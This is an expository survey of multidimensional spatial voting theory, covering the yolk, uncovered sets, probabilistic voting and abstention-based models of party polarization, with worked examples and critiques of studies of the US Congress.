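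With only two issues, the smooth version allows much less movement. At (7, 4), any small step that brings the policy closer to both B and C also brings it closer to A. Every small step that a majority supports therefore moves towards A, and a smooth path that starts inside the triangle cannot leave it. McKelvey's sequences can leave because they jump over the lines between voters. Miller complains that people often confuse the two theorems. With a third issue, small steps can move the policy almost anywhere, even with these three voters. Mellacher found that European parties rarely make dramatic shifts, so the number of issues matters a good deal here.

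### From possible votes to party platforms

These theorems do not imply, for several reasons, that parties competing on more than one issue will drift to the extremes. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) described how some scholars had already gone further and feared that politics had no regularities left to explain, since "anything can happen". Fiorina and Shepsle thought this a serious overreaction.

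McKelvey proved that a sequence of votes exists, but someone still has to choose each proposal, and a sequence that leads far from the center needs someone who wants that outcome. A committee chair might want it, but Miller points out that the chair would have to know every member's preferences and count on the members always to vote accordingly. A party that wants only to win has no such outcome in mind. Facing a rival at (3, 2), it can win from (3, 0), but it can also win from (3, 1), which is closer to its rival.

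Distant positions are also risky. A party at (7, 4) beats a rival at (1, 1.5) but loses all three votes if the rival moves to (3, 2). A party at (3, 2) never loses by more than two votes to one, wherever its rival goes.

If two parties have different platforms, either one still gains votes by moving straight towards the other, because this shifts the halfway line between them in its favour. This is true whether or not there is a majority winner. The theorems cannot explain parties that take up positions far apart and stay there, because they describe an electorate in which some party always has a reason to move.

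The voters in these sequences are also short-sighted. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, asked what happens if they look one vote ahead. In the triangle, B prefers (3, 0) to (3, 2). But if (3, 0) is adopted, A and C can replace it with (1, 1.5), which B likes less than (3, 2), so a cautious B votes against (3, 0). Rubinstein proved that at least one position is stable when voters reason this way, provided the set of positions is bounded and preferences and the voting rule meet certain conditions.

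His voters are perhaps too cautious. He admitted that the feared outcome might be reachable from the existing position anyway, in which case voters gain nothing by refusing the improvement. He also admitted that a stable position may be one that everybody dislikes. The argument applies better to a committee that votes repeatedly than to an election between two platforms. But it shows that endless cycling depends on how voters behave as well as on which policies they prefer.

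Fiorina and Shepsle also questioned how much an equilibrium would tell us if one existed. In one of their examples, four voters choose among five options, and an option needs at least three votes to beat another. Four of the options beat one another in a cycle. The fifth ties with each of them, so it is an equilibrium because nothing beats it. But a group that starts at another option never moves to it, because it doesn't beat any of them. An equilibrium may thus keep a group that is already there without attracting one that starts elsewhere, and the lack of an equilibrium does not mean that outcomes are arbitrary. McKelvey himself, in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change* (1983), derived bounds around the middle of the electorate within which two competing candidates should stay.

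## The view that two parties stay near the centre on several issues

The instability theorems leave open how far two parties will move from the middle of the electorate. If every platform can be beaten, the parties may keep changing their positions forever, but McKelvey's bounds imply that they need not go far from the middle. Other theorists argue that the parties can even settle there if votes are partly a matter of chance.

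### Electorates with a clear centre

The one-issue result also holds for several issues when opinions follow a bell curve. With two issues, the bell curve is a hill, with most voters near the average position and fewer further out in every direction. Any straight line through the top of the hill has half the voters on each side, so the average is a median in all directions. This is still true when opinions on the two issues are correlated, which stretches the hill into a ridge, for example if people who want more public spending also tend to want more immigration.

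Davis, Hinich and Morris DeGroot proved in 1972 that the party nearer to such a centre always wins, because the centre and more than half the voters are on that party's side of the halfway line. Miller treats this theorem as the two-issue counterpart of the median voter's power on one issue.

Suppose voters' average position on two issues is (50, 50) and opinions on each issue have a standard deviation of 15, so that about two thirds of voters are within 15 points of the average on that issue. If one party stands at the average and its rival stands 12 points away, the line halfway between them is 6 points from the average, and the party at the centre gets about 66 per cent of the vote. Its share is the same with three issues or ten if opinions on each have the same spread and are unrelated to one another, so extra issues alone do not separate the parties in this electorate.

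### The yolk

Few electorates are exactly symmetrical. In every direction there is still a *median line*, with no more than half the voters on either side, but these lines no longer all cross at one point. They usually pass through a fairly small central region. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them. With three or more issues, the lines become planes and the circle becomes a ball.

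For the three voters at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6), whose majority votes could cycle, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle. Its centre is at about (3, 1.9), close to the natural compromise of (3, 2), and its radius is about 1.9. The yolk is large because the voters' positions are far from symmetric around any point.

The yolk limits how far out a winning platform can be. If the yolk has radius $r$ and a rival stands at distance $d$ from its centre, a party directly across the centre wins when it is nearer than the rival to the median line perpendicular to the line between them. That median line passes through the yolk, so it is at most $d+r$ from the rival. The party can therefore win only within $2(d+r)$ of the rival, which is within $d+2r$ of the centre. Winning platforms in other directions are no further from the centre than this. A platform therefore beats any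 other that is more than $2r$ further from the centre.

McKelvey's sequences of votes still exist, but each vote moves the policy outwards by at most $2r$. If the yolk is small, a sequence that ends far from the centre needs many votes. Miller adds that for each vote to move the policy outwards by close to $2r$, the proposals must jump back and forth across the electorate.

A party doesn't need to move far to win, because if one platform beats another, every position on the straight line between them also beats the losing platform.

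### How large the yolk is

*On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) collects computer simulations in which voters' ideal points fall at random on a square 10 units wide. The yolk's average radius was 0.66 with 25 voters, 0.44 with 75 and about 0.175 with 701 to 1,001. In larger electorates the radius seems to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, as sampling error does in an opinion poll.

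Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, assumed that each voter's ideal point is drawn at random from the same distribution. He proved that as the number of voters grows, the yolk shrinks to the distribution's centre with probability one if the distribution is *strictly centred*, meaning that every half of the plane that leaves out the centre holds less than half of the probability. Bell curves meet this condition, as do voters spread evenly over a disc or a square.

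In the proof, a line some distance from the centre can be a median line only if at least half the voters happen to lie beyond it, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the electorate grows. The number of lines to check grows much more slowly, because one or two voters are enough to fix each of them. So the chance that any distant line is a median line goes to zero. Tovey's formula is too loose to be useful for 100 voters. For 600 voters on a square with sides of 1, it gives a chance below 0.000064 that the yolk's radius exceeds 0.2.

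The yolk does not shrink to a point as the number of voters grows if the distribution is smooth and not strictly centred, or if it puts its weight on a few positions that do not lie on one line. Tovey's simplest example puts a third of the probability on each corner of an equilateral triangle whose corners are 1 unit from its centre. With more voters, the yolk's radius approaches one half, which is also its radius with three voters, one at each corner.

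If voters are drawn at random and are equally likely to be at each corner of a square, the yolk does not settle in one place as more are drawn. The voters almost never divide exactly equally, so one of any two opposite sides has slightly more than half of them, and only that side is a median line. A few more voters can change which side that is, and the yolk then jumps to another part of the square.

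These examples are extreme because all the voters stand at the corners. If voters were spread evenly over Tovey's triangle, the yolk's radius would be about 0.06, roughly an eighth of its length with everyone at the corners. There would still be no equilibrium, but the region where the parties might end up would be small.

An electorate split into two hostile camps is a more realistic problem. Miller examined 435 ideal points in two clusters, 218 on the left and 217 on the right, resembling the US House of Representatives. Nearly all the median lines cross midway between the clusters, but at least one runs down the inner edge of the larger cluster. The yolk is therefore much larger than in a single-peaked electorate of the same size, and it lies against the moderate wing of the majority. If one person changed sides, the yolk would move to the other cluster.

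This differs less from the one-issue theorem than it seems to. On a single issue, the median of these 435 people would be the most moderate member of the larger camp, and one defection would also move the median across the gap. One defection can move the centre so far because the camps are split, and the extra issue makes the centre's position less precise.

Tovey warned against concluding that chance had removed the problem of instability, because small committees make many real decisions and the US Congress of the 1960s resembled a triangle. He suggested measuring how unstable an electorate could be by the radius of its yolk.

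### Platforms a party should never choose

A party that cannot find an unbeatable platform can still rule out bad ones. Platform $x$ *covers* platform $y$ if $x$ beats $y$ and also beats everything that $y$ beats. A party that wants only to win then has no reason to offer $y$, because $x$ wins whenever $y$ would and also wins against $y$. The platforms that no other platform covers form the *uncovered set*. In *Uncovered sets*, Duggan (2013) distinguishes three main definitions in the literature, all of which start from this idea.

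In the triangle, all three voters prefer (3, 2) to (7, 4), so any voter who prefers (7, 4) to a third platform also prefers (3, 2) to that platform. This means that (3, 2) covers (7, 4). More generally, if every voter prefers the same alternative to a platform, that platform is not in the uncovered set. This alone excludes the outlying positions that McKelvey's sequences can reach.

In the 1980s, McKelvey used the yolk to derive a tighter limit. Every uncovered platform is within $4r$ of the yolk's centre. Suppose $y$ is further out than that. The centre beats $y$, because $y$ is more than $2r$ away. Any platform that $y$ beats must also be more than $2r$ from the centre, because otherwise it would be more than $2r$ closer to the centre than $y$ and would win. The centre therefore beats those platforms too, so it covers $y$.

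In the simulations with 701 to 1,001 voters, $4r$ is 0.7 on a square 10 units wide, so two parties that avoid covered platforms can be at most 1.4 apart. Miller's computations suggest that the uncovered set usually extends only about $2r$ to $2.5r$ from the centre of the yolk, which would put the parties even closer together. With three voters, the limit rules out no platform inside their triangle, because a circle of radius $4r$ contains all of it.

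McKelvey showed that the uncovered set contains the equilibrium outcomes of both two-candidate competition in a large electorate and bargaining in a small committee. Different institutions may therefore lead to similar policies, even when none of those policies is a majority winner.

### Keeping the rival guessing

If every platform loses to some other, a party may do best with a *mixed strategy*, which assigns probabilities to several platforms so that its opponent cannot predict its choice. In the triangle, (3, 0) beats (3, 2), which beats (1, 1.5), which beats (3, 0). If these were the only platforms available, each party would choose each one with a probability of one third, as in rock, paper, scissors. Neither party could then improve its chances by favouring one platform.

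Adding (7, 4) to the list would not help. It beats only (1, 1.5), which (3, 2) also beats, and it loses to (3, 2). A party that sometimes offered (7, 4) would do better to offer (3, 2) instead.

*Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections* (Banks, Duggan and Le Breton, 1998) proves that the same reasoning works when parties can choose from infinitely many platforms. In any mixed-strategy equilibrium, both parties choose only from the uncovered set, as McKelvey had claimed in the 1980s.

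The parties in such an equilibrium usually offer different platforms, which voters cannot predict, but the differences would be slight in a large and roughly symmetrical electorate. Parties are unlikely to choose their platforms at random, so the probabilities are more naturally read as each party's uncertainty about its rival. This reading fits the early part of a campaign better than the end, when each party can see what the other has promised and one of them would like to change its own platform.

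Additional issues create more ways to beat a rival, but they may also make the best platform harder to find. *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* (Cleveland, de Keijzer and Polukarov, 2025) studies a candidate who knows every voter's ideal point and faces one opponent whose platform is fixed. With two issues, a computer can quickly find the platform that wins the most votes, even for a large electorate. If the number of issues can grow without limit, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

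A simple rule usually gets a party nearly all the votes it needs. The party compares two positions very close to its opponent's, on opposite sides of it, and takes the better one. Every voter prefers one of the two to the opponent's position, except those on or next to the dividing line, so the better one attracts about half the electorate or more. A party that cannot solve the harder problem therefore has good reason to stay close to its rival.

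### The 64 per cent rule

Another way to score a platform is by the largest share of the vote that any rival could win against it. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, trace this approach to Simpson and Gerald Kramer. A median in all directions has a score of 50 per cent. When no such median exists, the safest platforms are those with the lowest score.

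In the worst case, scores rise quickly with the number of issues. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 that with $n$ issues, some electorates have no platform with a score below $n/(n+1)$. For two issues this minimum is two thirds, as in the triangle, where any position can lose by two votes to one. For nine issues it is 90 per cent.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, argued that such electorates are unusual because their members have so little in common. They restricted individual voters' preferences and how those preferences vary across the electorate. Under these restrictions, cycles disappear if a proposal needs 64 per cent of the vote to replace the existing policy. In 1991 they extended the result to a much wider class of electorates and showed that no proposal can defeat the average voter's favourite position under the 64 per cent rule. The figure does not depend on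 the number of issues.

The main condition is that voters' ideal points fill a bounded region without gaps or dents, and that their density is σ-concave. Roughly, this means that the density has a single peak and never dips between groups of voters. Two separate camps of voters violate the condition, and so do three voters at the corners of a triangle.

In the triangle example, meeting the condition reduces the share of votes a rival can win against a party at the average position. If voters are spread evenly over the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6), their average position is (3, 2), the same as for the three voters at the corners. A rival does best by standing just to one side of it. For example, a rival slightly below it on the second issue wins everyone whose position on that issue is under 2, which is five ninths of the electorate, or 55.6 per cent. When everyone was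 at a corner, a rival could win two thirds.

The theorem implies that a party at the average position can lose by at most 64 to 36, but an ordinary election is decided at 50 per cent, and a 64 to 36 defeat would be a landslide. The average position is therefore stable only if something protects the party that holds it, such as voters who stay with the government unless they see a clear improvement. Without such protection, the theorem gives a losing party no reason to stay there.

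Crès and Ünver suggest a way to get back to 50 per cent. Ideology links parties' positions on different issues, so parties do not choose each position separately. In their illustration, candidates who want to spend more on military helicopters also want to spend slightly less on kindergartens, so all the platforms lie along one line although there are two issues. Crès and Ünver took Greenberg's worst case and chose the links between issues at random, while keeping the number of ideological dimensions fixed. As the number of issues grew, voters' positions within the ideological space became symmetrical, and the average position became an equilibrium under ordinary majority rule. Real ideologies are not random, so this does not show that actual electorates are symmetrical, but it does show that the number of issues matters less than the number of independent ways in which platforms can differ.

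### Votes as probabilities

All the arguments so far assume that a voter who is even slightly closer to one party is certain to vote for it. In models of *probabilistic voting*, a closer platform only raises the chance that the voter chooses that party, because the voter may also dislike a candidate's manner or remember something that the parties cannot observe. Melvin Hinich, Peter Coughlin, Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull developed such models in the 1970s and 1980s.

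In a simple version, there are $n$ voters, voter $i$ has an ideal point $v_i$, and dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, so that a platform $x$ gives satisfaction $u_i(x) = -\lVert x - v_i\rVert^2$. If the parties offer $a$ and $b$, the probability that the voter chooses the first party is

$$p_i = \frac12 + \frac{u_i(a) - u_i(b)}{2\xi}.$$

The number $\xi$ measures how much chance matters, and it has to be large enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. Adding up the probabilities gives the first party's expected vote:

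$$\frac n2 + \frac{1}{2\xi}\left[\sum_i u_i(a) - \sum_i u_i(b)\right].$$

The first party controls only $a$, so it chooses the platform with the greatest total satisfaction, whatever its rival does. The second party does the same with $b$. Writing $m$ for the average of the ideal points, the total is

$$\sum_i u_i(a) = -n\lVert a - m\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lVert v_i - m\rVert^2.$$

The last sum does not depend on $a$, so the total is greatest when $a = m$. Both parties therefore stand at the average position, and neither gains by leaving it. The derivation does not depend on the number of issues or on the symmetry of the electorate.

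The three voters in the triangle now have an equilibrium at (3, 2). When voting was certain, (3, 0) defeated it because A and B were slightly closer to (3, 0), although C was much further from it. With $\xi = 50$, A and B each vote for (3, 2) with probability 0.46 and C with probability 0.70, so (3, 2) is expected to win by 1.62 votes to 1.38. A strong preference now counts for more than a weak one, so a party can no longer gain by moving slightly closer to two voters and much further from the third.

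If chance matters less, the equilibrium can disappear. With $\xi = 4$, the formula gives A and B no chance of voting for (3, 2), and (3, 0) again wins by two votes to one. So the theory works only if voters are unpredictable enough. The further apart they are, the more unpredictable they must be, because wider disagreements make the differences in satisfaction larger.

Probabilistic voting also changes the one-issue result. Two parties still converge, but on the voters' average position, which may differ from the median. This holds only if all voters respond equally strongly to differences between the platforms. If C responded twice as strongly as A and B, C's ideal point would count double and both parties would move to (3, 3). Lindbeck and Weibull used this idea to explain why parties favour groups whose votes are easiest to win. Later work by Norman Schofield and others adds unequal party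 reputations, which can make the average position unstable.

### An equilibrium away from the centre

An equilibrium on many issues can lie away from the centre. In *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that their model, with any number of issues, always has an equilibrium in which each party chooses a single platform. They too made the chance of winning change gradually with the platforms, but they assumed different goals for voters and parties.

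In this model a platform is an arrow. Its direction shows which way the party wants to move policy on each issue, and its length, which is at most 1, shows how strongly. A voter's preferences are also an arrow. The voter's benefit from a platform is the sum, over all issues, of the voter's position times the party's. A voter at (0.1, −0.1) wants slightly more spending on education and slightly lower taxes. The platforms (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.1, 0.1) are equally far from this voter, but the first gives a benefit of 0.06 and the second a loss of 0.02. Voters in this model never think a party goes too far in a direction they favour.

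Each party has a fixed group of supporters and tries to maximise their expected benefit from the election, whichever party wins. A party's chance of winning rises with the total benefit its platform gives all voters. Lin and colleagues found that both parties always choose arrows of full length, so they may compromise over direction but not over strength.

With a single issue, there are only two directions, so the parties stand at opposite ends of the scale if their supporters lean opposite ways on balance, and at the same end if both groups lean the same way. A second issue allows some compromise. Suppose one party's supporters, taken together, care only about the first issue, and the other's care equally strongly but only about the second, so that their arrows are at right angles. In equilibrium, each party turns its platform about 10 degrees towards the other's, leaving them about 70 degrees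 apart.

When their supporters disagree, the parties are already as far apart as possible with only one issue. The separation therefore comes from voters' taste for strong positions and the parties' loyalty to their supporters, not from the extra issues.

Lin and colleagues also simulated parties that repeatedly adjust their platforms in whatever direction improves their own result. They ran 10,000 trials for each of two kinds of electorate, and about 93 per cent ended at or near an equilibrium. A slower method, which searches a grid of possible platforms, is guaranteed to find an approximate equilibrium. The model therefore allows stable competition on many issues, but parties in the same electorate could settle at different equilibria depending on where they started.

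### The assumption that everyone votes

The arguments for staying near the centre depend on full turnout. In those based on the yolk and the uncovered set, everyone votes for the nearer party, however far away it is. Probabilistic voting models treat each person's choice of party as uncertain, but the probabilities for the two parties still add up to one, so a voter whom one party loses always goes to the other.

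In the simple probabilistic model, exactly how voters' dissatisfaction grows with distance matters less for convergence than whether voters abstain. If dissatisfaction levelled off with distance instead of growing with its square, the platform with the greatest total satisfaction might not be the average, but both parties would still seek the same platform. With abstention, a vote that one party loses may not go to the other. Suppose half the voters are at (20, 50) and half at (80, 50), and nobody votes for a party more than 25 points away. If both parties stand at the average position, (50, 50), neither gets any votes.

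## The view that dissatisfied voters who stay home pull parties apart

If voters can stay home, a party that moves towards its rival may lose more votes at its own end of the scale than it wins in the middle.

In models of abstention, voters stay home for two reasons. A voter abstains from *alienation* when every party is too far from their views to be worth a vote, and from *indifference* when the parties are so alike that the voter hardly cares which one wins. Both kinds of abstention can pull parties apart, but only under certain assumptions about what the parties want and how voters' opinions are spread.

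### Parties that are good enough

In *Why Are U.S. Parties So Polarized?*, Yang, Abrams and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that people often settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. A satisficing voter judges each party separately as acceptable or not, instead of comparing which is nearer.

Voters' ideal points lie on a single left–right scale and follow a bell curve with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. Party $i$ stands at $\mu_i$. A voter at distance $d$ from the party finds it acceptable with probability

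$$s_i(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

This is the *satisfaction function*. Its width $\sigma_i$ is the party's *tolerance*, which Yang and colleagues also call inclusiveness. A voter who agrees with the party exactly always finds it acceptable. The probability falls to 61 per cent at a distance equal to the tolerance, and to 14 per cent at twice that distance.

Voters who find only one party acceptable vote for it. Those who accept both choose between them at random, even if one is much nearer, and those who accept neither stay home. The probability that a voter supports party $i$ against party $j$ is therefore

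$$p_i = s_i(1-s_j) + \tfrac12 s_i s_j.$$

Someone who accepts the left party with probability 0.6 and the right party with probability 0.2 votes left with probability 0.54, votes right with probability 0.14 and stays home with probability 0.32. Adding up these probabilities over the whole electorate gives each party's expected vote, $V_i$. Each party then moves in whichever direction wins it more votes, and moves faster when there is more to gain:

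$$\frac{d\mu_i}{dt} = k\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial \mu_i}.$$

Suppose the voters' standard deviation is 1 and both parties have a tolerance of 0.5. If both stand at the centre, each gets the votes of 28 per cent of the electorate, and 44 per cent stay home. If one stands 0.42 to the left of the centre and the other 0.42 to the right, each gets 33 per cent, because they compete for fewer of the same voters and reach more of those further out.

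### How far apart the parties settle

If the parties have the same tolerance $\sigma$, they settle at equal distances $\mu^*$ on either side of the centre. Measuring both quantities in units of the voters' standard deviation, Yang and colleagues derive

$$(\mu^*)^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sigma^2+1}{\sigma^2+2}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{(\sigma^2+1)^3}{4\sigma^4(\sigma^2+2)}\right].$$

The logarithm is positive only if the tolerance is below about 0.807. Above that value both parties move to the centre, and below it they settle $2\mu^*$ apart. The formula gives these distances:

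| Tolerance | Distance between the parties |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |

The distance between the parties peaks at a tolerance of about 0.47 and shrinks as tolerance falls further. Parties with very narrow appeal share few voters even when they are fairly close together, so each can stand near the centre, where there are the most voters. The paper's central prediction, that less tolerance means more polarization, therefore holds only above that level. The parties do not become extreme even at the peak, where each is 0.42 standard deviations from the centre and about a third of voters lie between them. Yang and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations with two issues.

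They describe the change at 0.807 as a "subcritical pitchfork bifurcation". That term normally means that the parties would jump apart at the threshold, and that for some tolerances just above it they could either meet or stay apart, depending on where they started. In their own formula, however, the distance grows continuously from zero as the tolerance falls below the threshold, which is also where the centre stops being stable. Mathematicians call this kind of change supercritical. The distance still grows quickly, more than tripling as the tolerance falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

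The threshold applies when both parties keep adjusting. If one party stays at the centre, the other gains nothing by leaving until the tolerance falls to about 0.51. Between 0.51 and 0.807 the centre is therefore an equilibrium in the usual sense, but a fragile one, because if both parties drift slightly off it in opposite directions, each gains by going further.

Yang and colleagues get the usual convergence on the centre when voters always back the nearest party. But this comparison changes two things at once, because these voters never abstain and never choose at random.

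Abstention alone is enough to separate the parties. If voters consider only the nearer party, and vote for it with the probability given by the satisfaction function, a party that leaves a shared position at the centre gains votes whenever its tolerance is smaller than the voters' standard deviation. The parties start to separate when tolerance falls below 1 standard deviation, compared with 0.807 when the model includes random choice between parties.

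### Winning votes or winning the election

In the theorem for one issue, candidates care about winning, whereas these parties try to get as many votes as possible. The two aims lead to the same platforms when everyone votes, because one party's gain is the other's loss, but they can conflict when some voters abstain.

If the two parties are again at the centre, with a tolerance of 0.5, and one of them moves out by 0.2, its vote rises from 28.05 to 28.07 per cent of the electorate. But the party that moved loses the election, because its rival now shares fewer central voters and its rival's vote rises to 28.78 per cent.

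In the paper's supplement, Yang and colleagues modelled parties that maximise their share of the votes cast. With only two parties, both return to the median. They separate if even a very small minor party can pick up voters the major parties have lost. When the authors compared a version with two major and two minor parties to US data, the results were similar to the original ones. So on one issue, with a single-peaked electorate, alienation separates the parties only if they seek more votes, not just a larger share, or face competition from a third party.

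### The test on Congress

Yang and colleagues tested the model on the US Congress from 1861 to 2015. They used DW-NOMINATE scores, which place legislators who usually vote together close together on a scale. They took a party's position to be the average score of its members in the House and Senate. They set its tolerance to the standard deviation of those scores multiplied by a constant, reasoning that a party with varied legislators can appeal to more distant voters.

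The simulation started from the two parties' real positions in 1861. The researchers then supplied only the tolerances, updated for each two-year Congress, and the model calculated the parties' later positions while the voters stayed the same. Yang and colleagues chose three numbers to fit the record as closely as possible: a standard deviation of 0.93 for the voters, a multiplier of 3.73 for tolerance and a speed of 2.54 for the parties' movements. With these values, the parties should meet at the centre only if the standard deviation of their legislators' scores is above about 0.20.

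The predicted and actual distances between the parties had a correlation of 0.75. The model reproduced the growing distance since the 1960s without any change in the electorate, which fits surveys in which the public stayed mostly moderate while Congress divided. Its clearest errors were around the two world wars and during the Republicans' recent move to the right.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the spread of legislators' scores and the distance between the parties have a correlation of −0.77 in the same data without any model. The simulation received the spread as an input, so it could do well just by turning a narrower spread into a larger distance. The fitted electorate is also hard to reconcile with a moderate public. DW-NOMINATE scores run from roughly −1 to 1, and a standard deviation of 0.93 puts more than a quarter of voters outside that range, further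 out than almost any legislator.

### Does the spread of legislators measure tolerance?

The main doubt about the test is that legislators' voting records may not reveal how tolerant voters are. A narrower spread may be a result of polarization or just another sign of it. For example, if a party has three legislators at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their average is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.16. If someone at 0.5 replaces the moderate at 0.1, the average rises to 0.43 and the standard deviation falls to 0.09. The party has become more extreme and more uniform without any change in voters' tolerance.

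Something like this happened in the American South, where Republicans replaced conservative Democrats over several decades. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this realignment, primaries and campaign finance.

They also estimated tolerance without using data on legislators, from a long-running series of surveys called the American National Election Studies. In 18 survey years between 1972 and 2012, about 55,700 people placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and rated their feelings towards liberals and conservatives from 0 to 100. Yang and colleagues counted a rating of 50 or more as satisfaction, placed liberals at 1 and conservatives at 7, and measured how quickly satisfaction fell as the distance between a person and the group grew.

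The survey estimate of tolerance correlated at 0.51 with the estimate from Congress and at −0.58 with the distance between the parties. This is some evidence that the two estimates measure the same thing, but it rests on only 18 points in time. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people may have cooled towards the other side because the parties had moved apart.

The survey estimates also conflict with the model in a way the paper does not discuss. For 2012 the estimated tolerance was 3.3 points on the seven-point scale. The standard deviation of voters on such a scale cannot exceed 3, even if half of them are at each end, so tolerance was at least 1.1 times the voters' spread. At that level, well above 0.807, the model would have put both parties at the centre. Part of the explanation may be that a rating of 50 is neutral, and people who feel neutral about a party may not vote for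 it. The survey supports the claim that tolerance and polarization moved in opposite directions, but not the claim that tolerance was low enough to separate the parties.

### Voters who see little difference

Indifference can separate parties without any alienation. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026) puts voters on a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a personal cost of voting, such as the time it takes. The benefit of voting is how much nearer the preferred candidate is than the other, and people vote if it is at least as great as their cost.

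In the simplest case, voters are spread evenly along the line and voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With candidates at 0.25 and 0.75, a voter at 0.1 is 0.15 from one and 0.65 from the other. The benefit of voting is the difference, 0.5, so this person votes with probability 0.5. A voter at 0.4 has a benefit of 0.2 and votes with probability 0.2. A voter at 0.5 is equally far from both candidates and has no reason to vote.

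These positions, one quarter and three quarters of the way along the line, are the only equilibrium. If the left candidate moves slightly outwards, the quarter of the electorate to her left sees a bigger difference between the candidates and turns out more, while the quarter between her and the midpoint sees a smaller difference and turns out less. The gain and the loss cancel. If the candidates were closer together, more voters would be on the outer side of each candidate than between that candidate and the midpoint, so both would move out. At the equilibrium, three eighths of the electorate votes.

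Wolf and Meir show that when voting costs are evenly spread, half of the electorate lies between the candidates in every equilibrium, however opinions are distributed. The candidates can therefore separate even when opinions have a single peak, but only if voters respond directly to the difference between the platforms. In Ledyard's model, where citizens also weigh the chance that their own vote decides the election, the candidates converge.

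The separation depends on how strongly turnout responds when the difference between the candidates grows, not on low turnout itself. If some people never voted whatever the candidates did, turnout would be lower but the candidates would stay where they were. In one of Wolf and Meir's examples, half of the electorate never votes and most of the rest have low voting costs. Turnout falls from 37.5 to 26.9 per cent, and the candidates move closer together, from 0.5 apart to 0.42.

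According to Wolf and Meir, a study by Dreyer and Bauer of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016 found that parties became more extreme as their electorates polarized, most strongly where turnout was low. That fits the idea that abstention matters, but a country's turnout rate does not show how many non-voters would turn out for a bolder platform.

Wolf and Meir then add alienation, by making voters count the distance to their own candidate more heavily. If $\alpha$ is the extra weight, the distance between the candidates in the simplest case becomes

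$$\frac{2+\alpha}{4+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and as $\alpha$ grows the candidates approach opposite ends of the line. In the satisficing model, by contrast, very intolerant voters bring the parties back towards the centre. The shape of the electorate probably explains much of the difference, since Wolf and Meir spread voters evenly and Yang and colleagues put most of them in the middle. In one electorate concentrated near the centre, Wolf and Meir found that raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 4 increased the distance only from 0.238 to 0.250.

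As in the satisficing model, the result depends on the candidates' aims. A candidate who moves outwards also widens the difference between the candidates for her rival's supporters, so more of them vote. This matters to her if she wants the largest possible lead, but not if she cares only about her own vote total. When both candidates want the largest lead and no one abstains out of alienation, both return to the median. Costly voting alone therefore does not overturn the median voter theorem for parties that only want to win.

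With alienation, candidates who care only about their lead may still leave the median, depending on how opinions are distributed. A candidate gains nothing by moving slightly away from the centre if voters are most numerous there, but gains by doing so if the centre is relatively empty. The seven voters who would not vote for a distant party followed the same pattern. Wolf and Meir proved that candidates have no stable pair of positions in some electorates with an empty centre.

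### Abstention combined with other forces

Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, model elections with abstention, third parties, and a distribution of voters that can have two peaks. Positions run from 0 to 1, with third parties fixed at the two ends. Each voter can vote for either main candidate, vote for a third party, or stay home, and the probability of each choice is proportional to its score. A candidate's score falls with distance from the voter, and the score for staying home is highest when the two main candidates are equally far away.

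With the standard settings and candidates at 0.3 and 0.7, a voter at 0.5 stays home with probability 0.36 and votes for each main candidate with probability 0.30. A voter at 0.1 stays home with probability 0.32 and votes for a third party with probability 0.20. The main candidates thus lose votes both in the middle and at the edges, and their positions depend on how many voters are in each place. If the two peaks in the distribution of voters are close together, the candidates meet at the median. If the peaks are further apart, the candidates stand between them. If the peaks are further apart still, the candidates move beyond them and become more extreme than most of their voters.

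In a simpler version of the model, everyone votes for the nearest of the four parties, so nobody abstains and only the third parties at the ends push the main candidates apart. A main candidate who leaves the centre loses voters halfway to the rival and gains voters halfway to the third party. The candidates leave the median once there are more voters at each of 0.25 and 0.75 than at 0.5. If each camp has a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens when the peaks are about 0.31 apart, and the candidates move further out than the peaks when these are about 0.39 apart. Third parties can therefore separate the main candidates, as abstention can, by giving voters at the edges another party to vote for.

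Jones and colleagues also ran the full model on two real distributions of American opinion. In a 2017 survey with a median of 0.42, the candidates settled at 0.25 and 0.51. Among Twitter users, with a median of 0.57, they settled at 0.20 and 0.65. The survey distribution did not have two clear peaks, so a wide spread of opinion can be enough to keep candidates apart. But Jones and colleagues chose settings for voters' behaviour that seemed reasonable, rather than estimating them from elections. Their candidates, like those of Yang and colleagues, maximise their own votes.

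Steven Callander and Catherine Wilson (2007) also rely on competition from outside. As Wolf and Meir report, the model combines alienation with the possibility that new candidates enter, and the candidates take different positions. The threat of entry matters because, if two parties share the median, a newcomer who stands just to one side of them wins almost half the vote and the two old parties split the rest.

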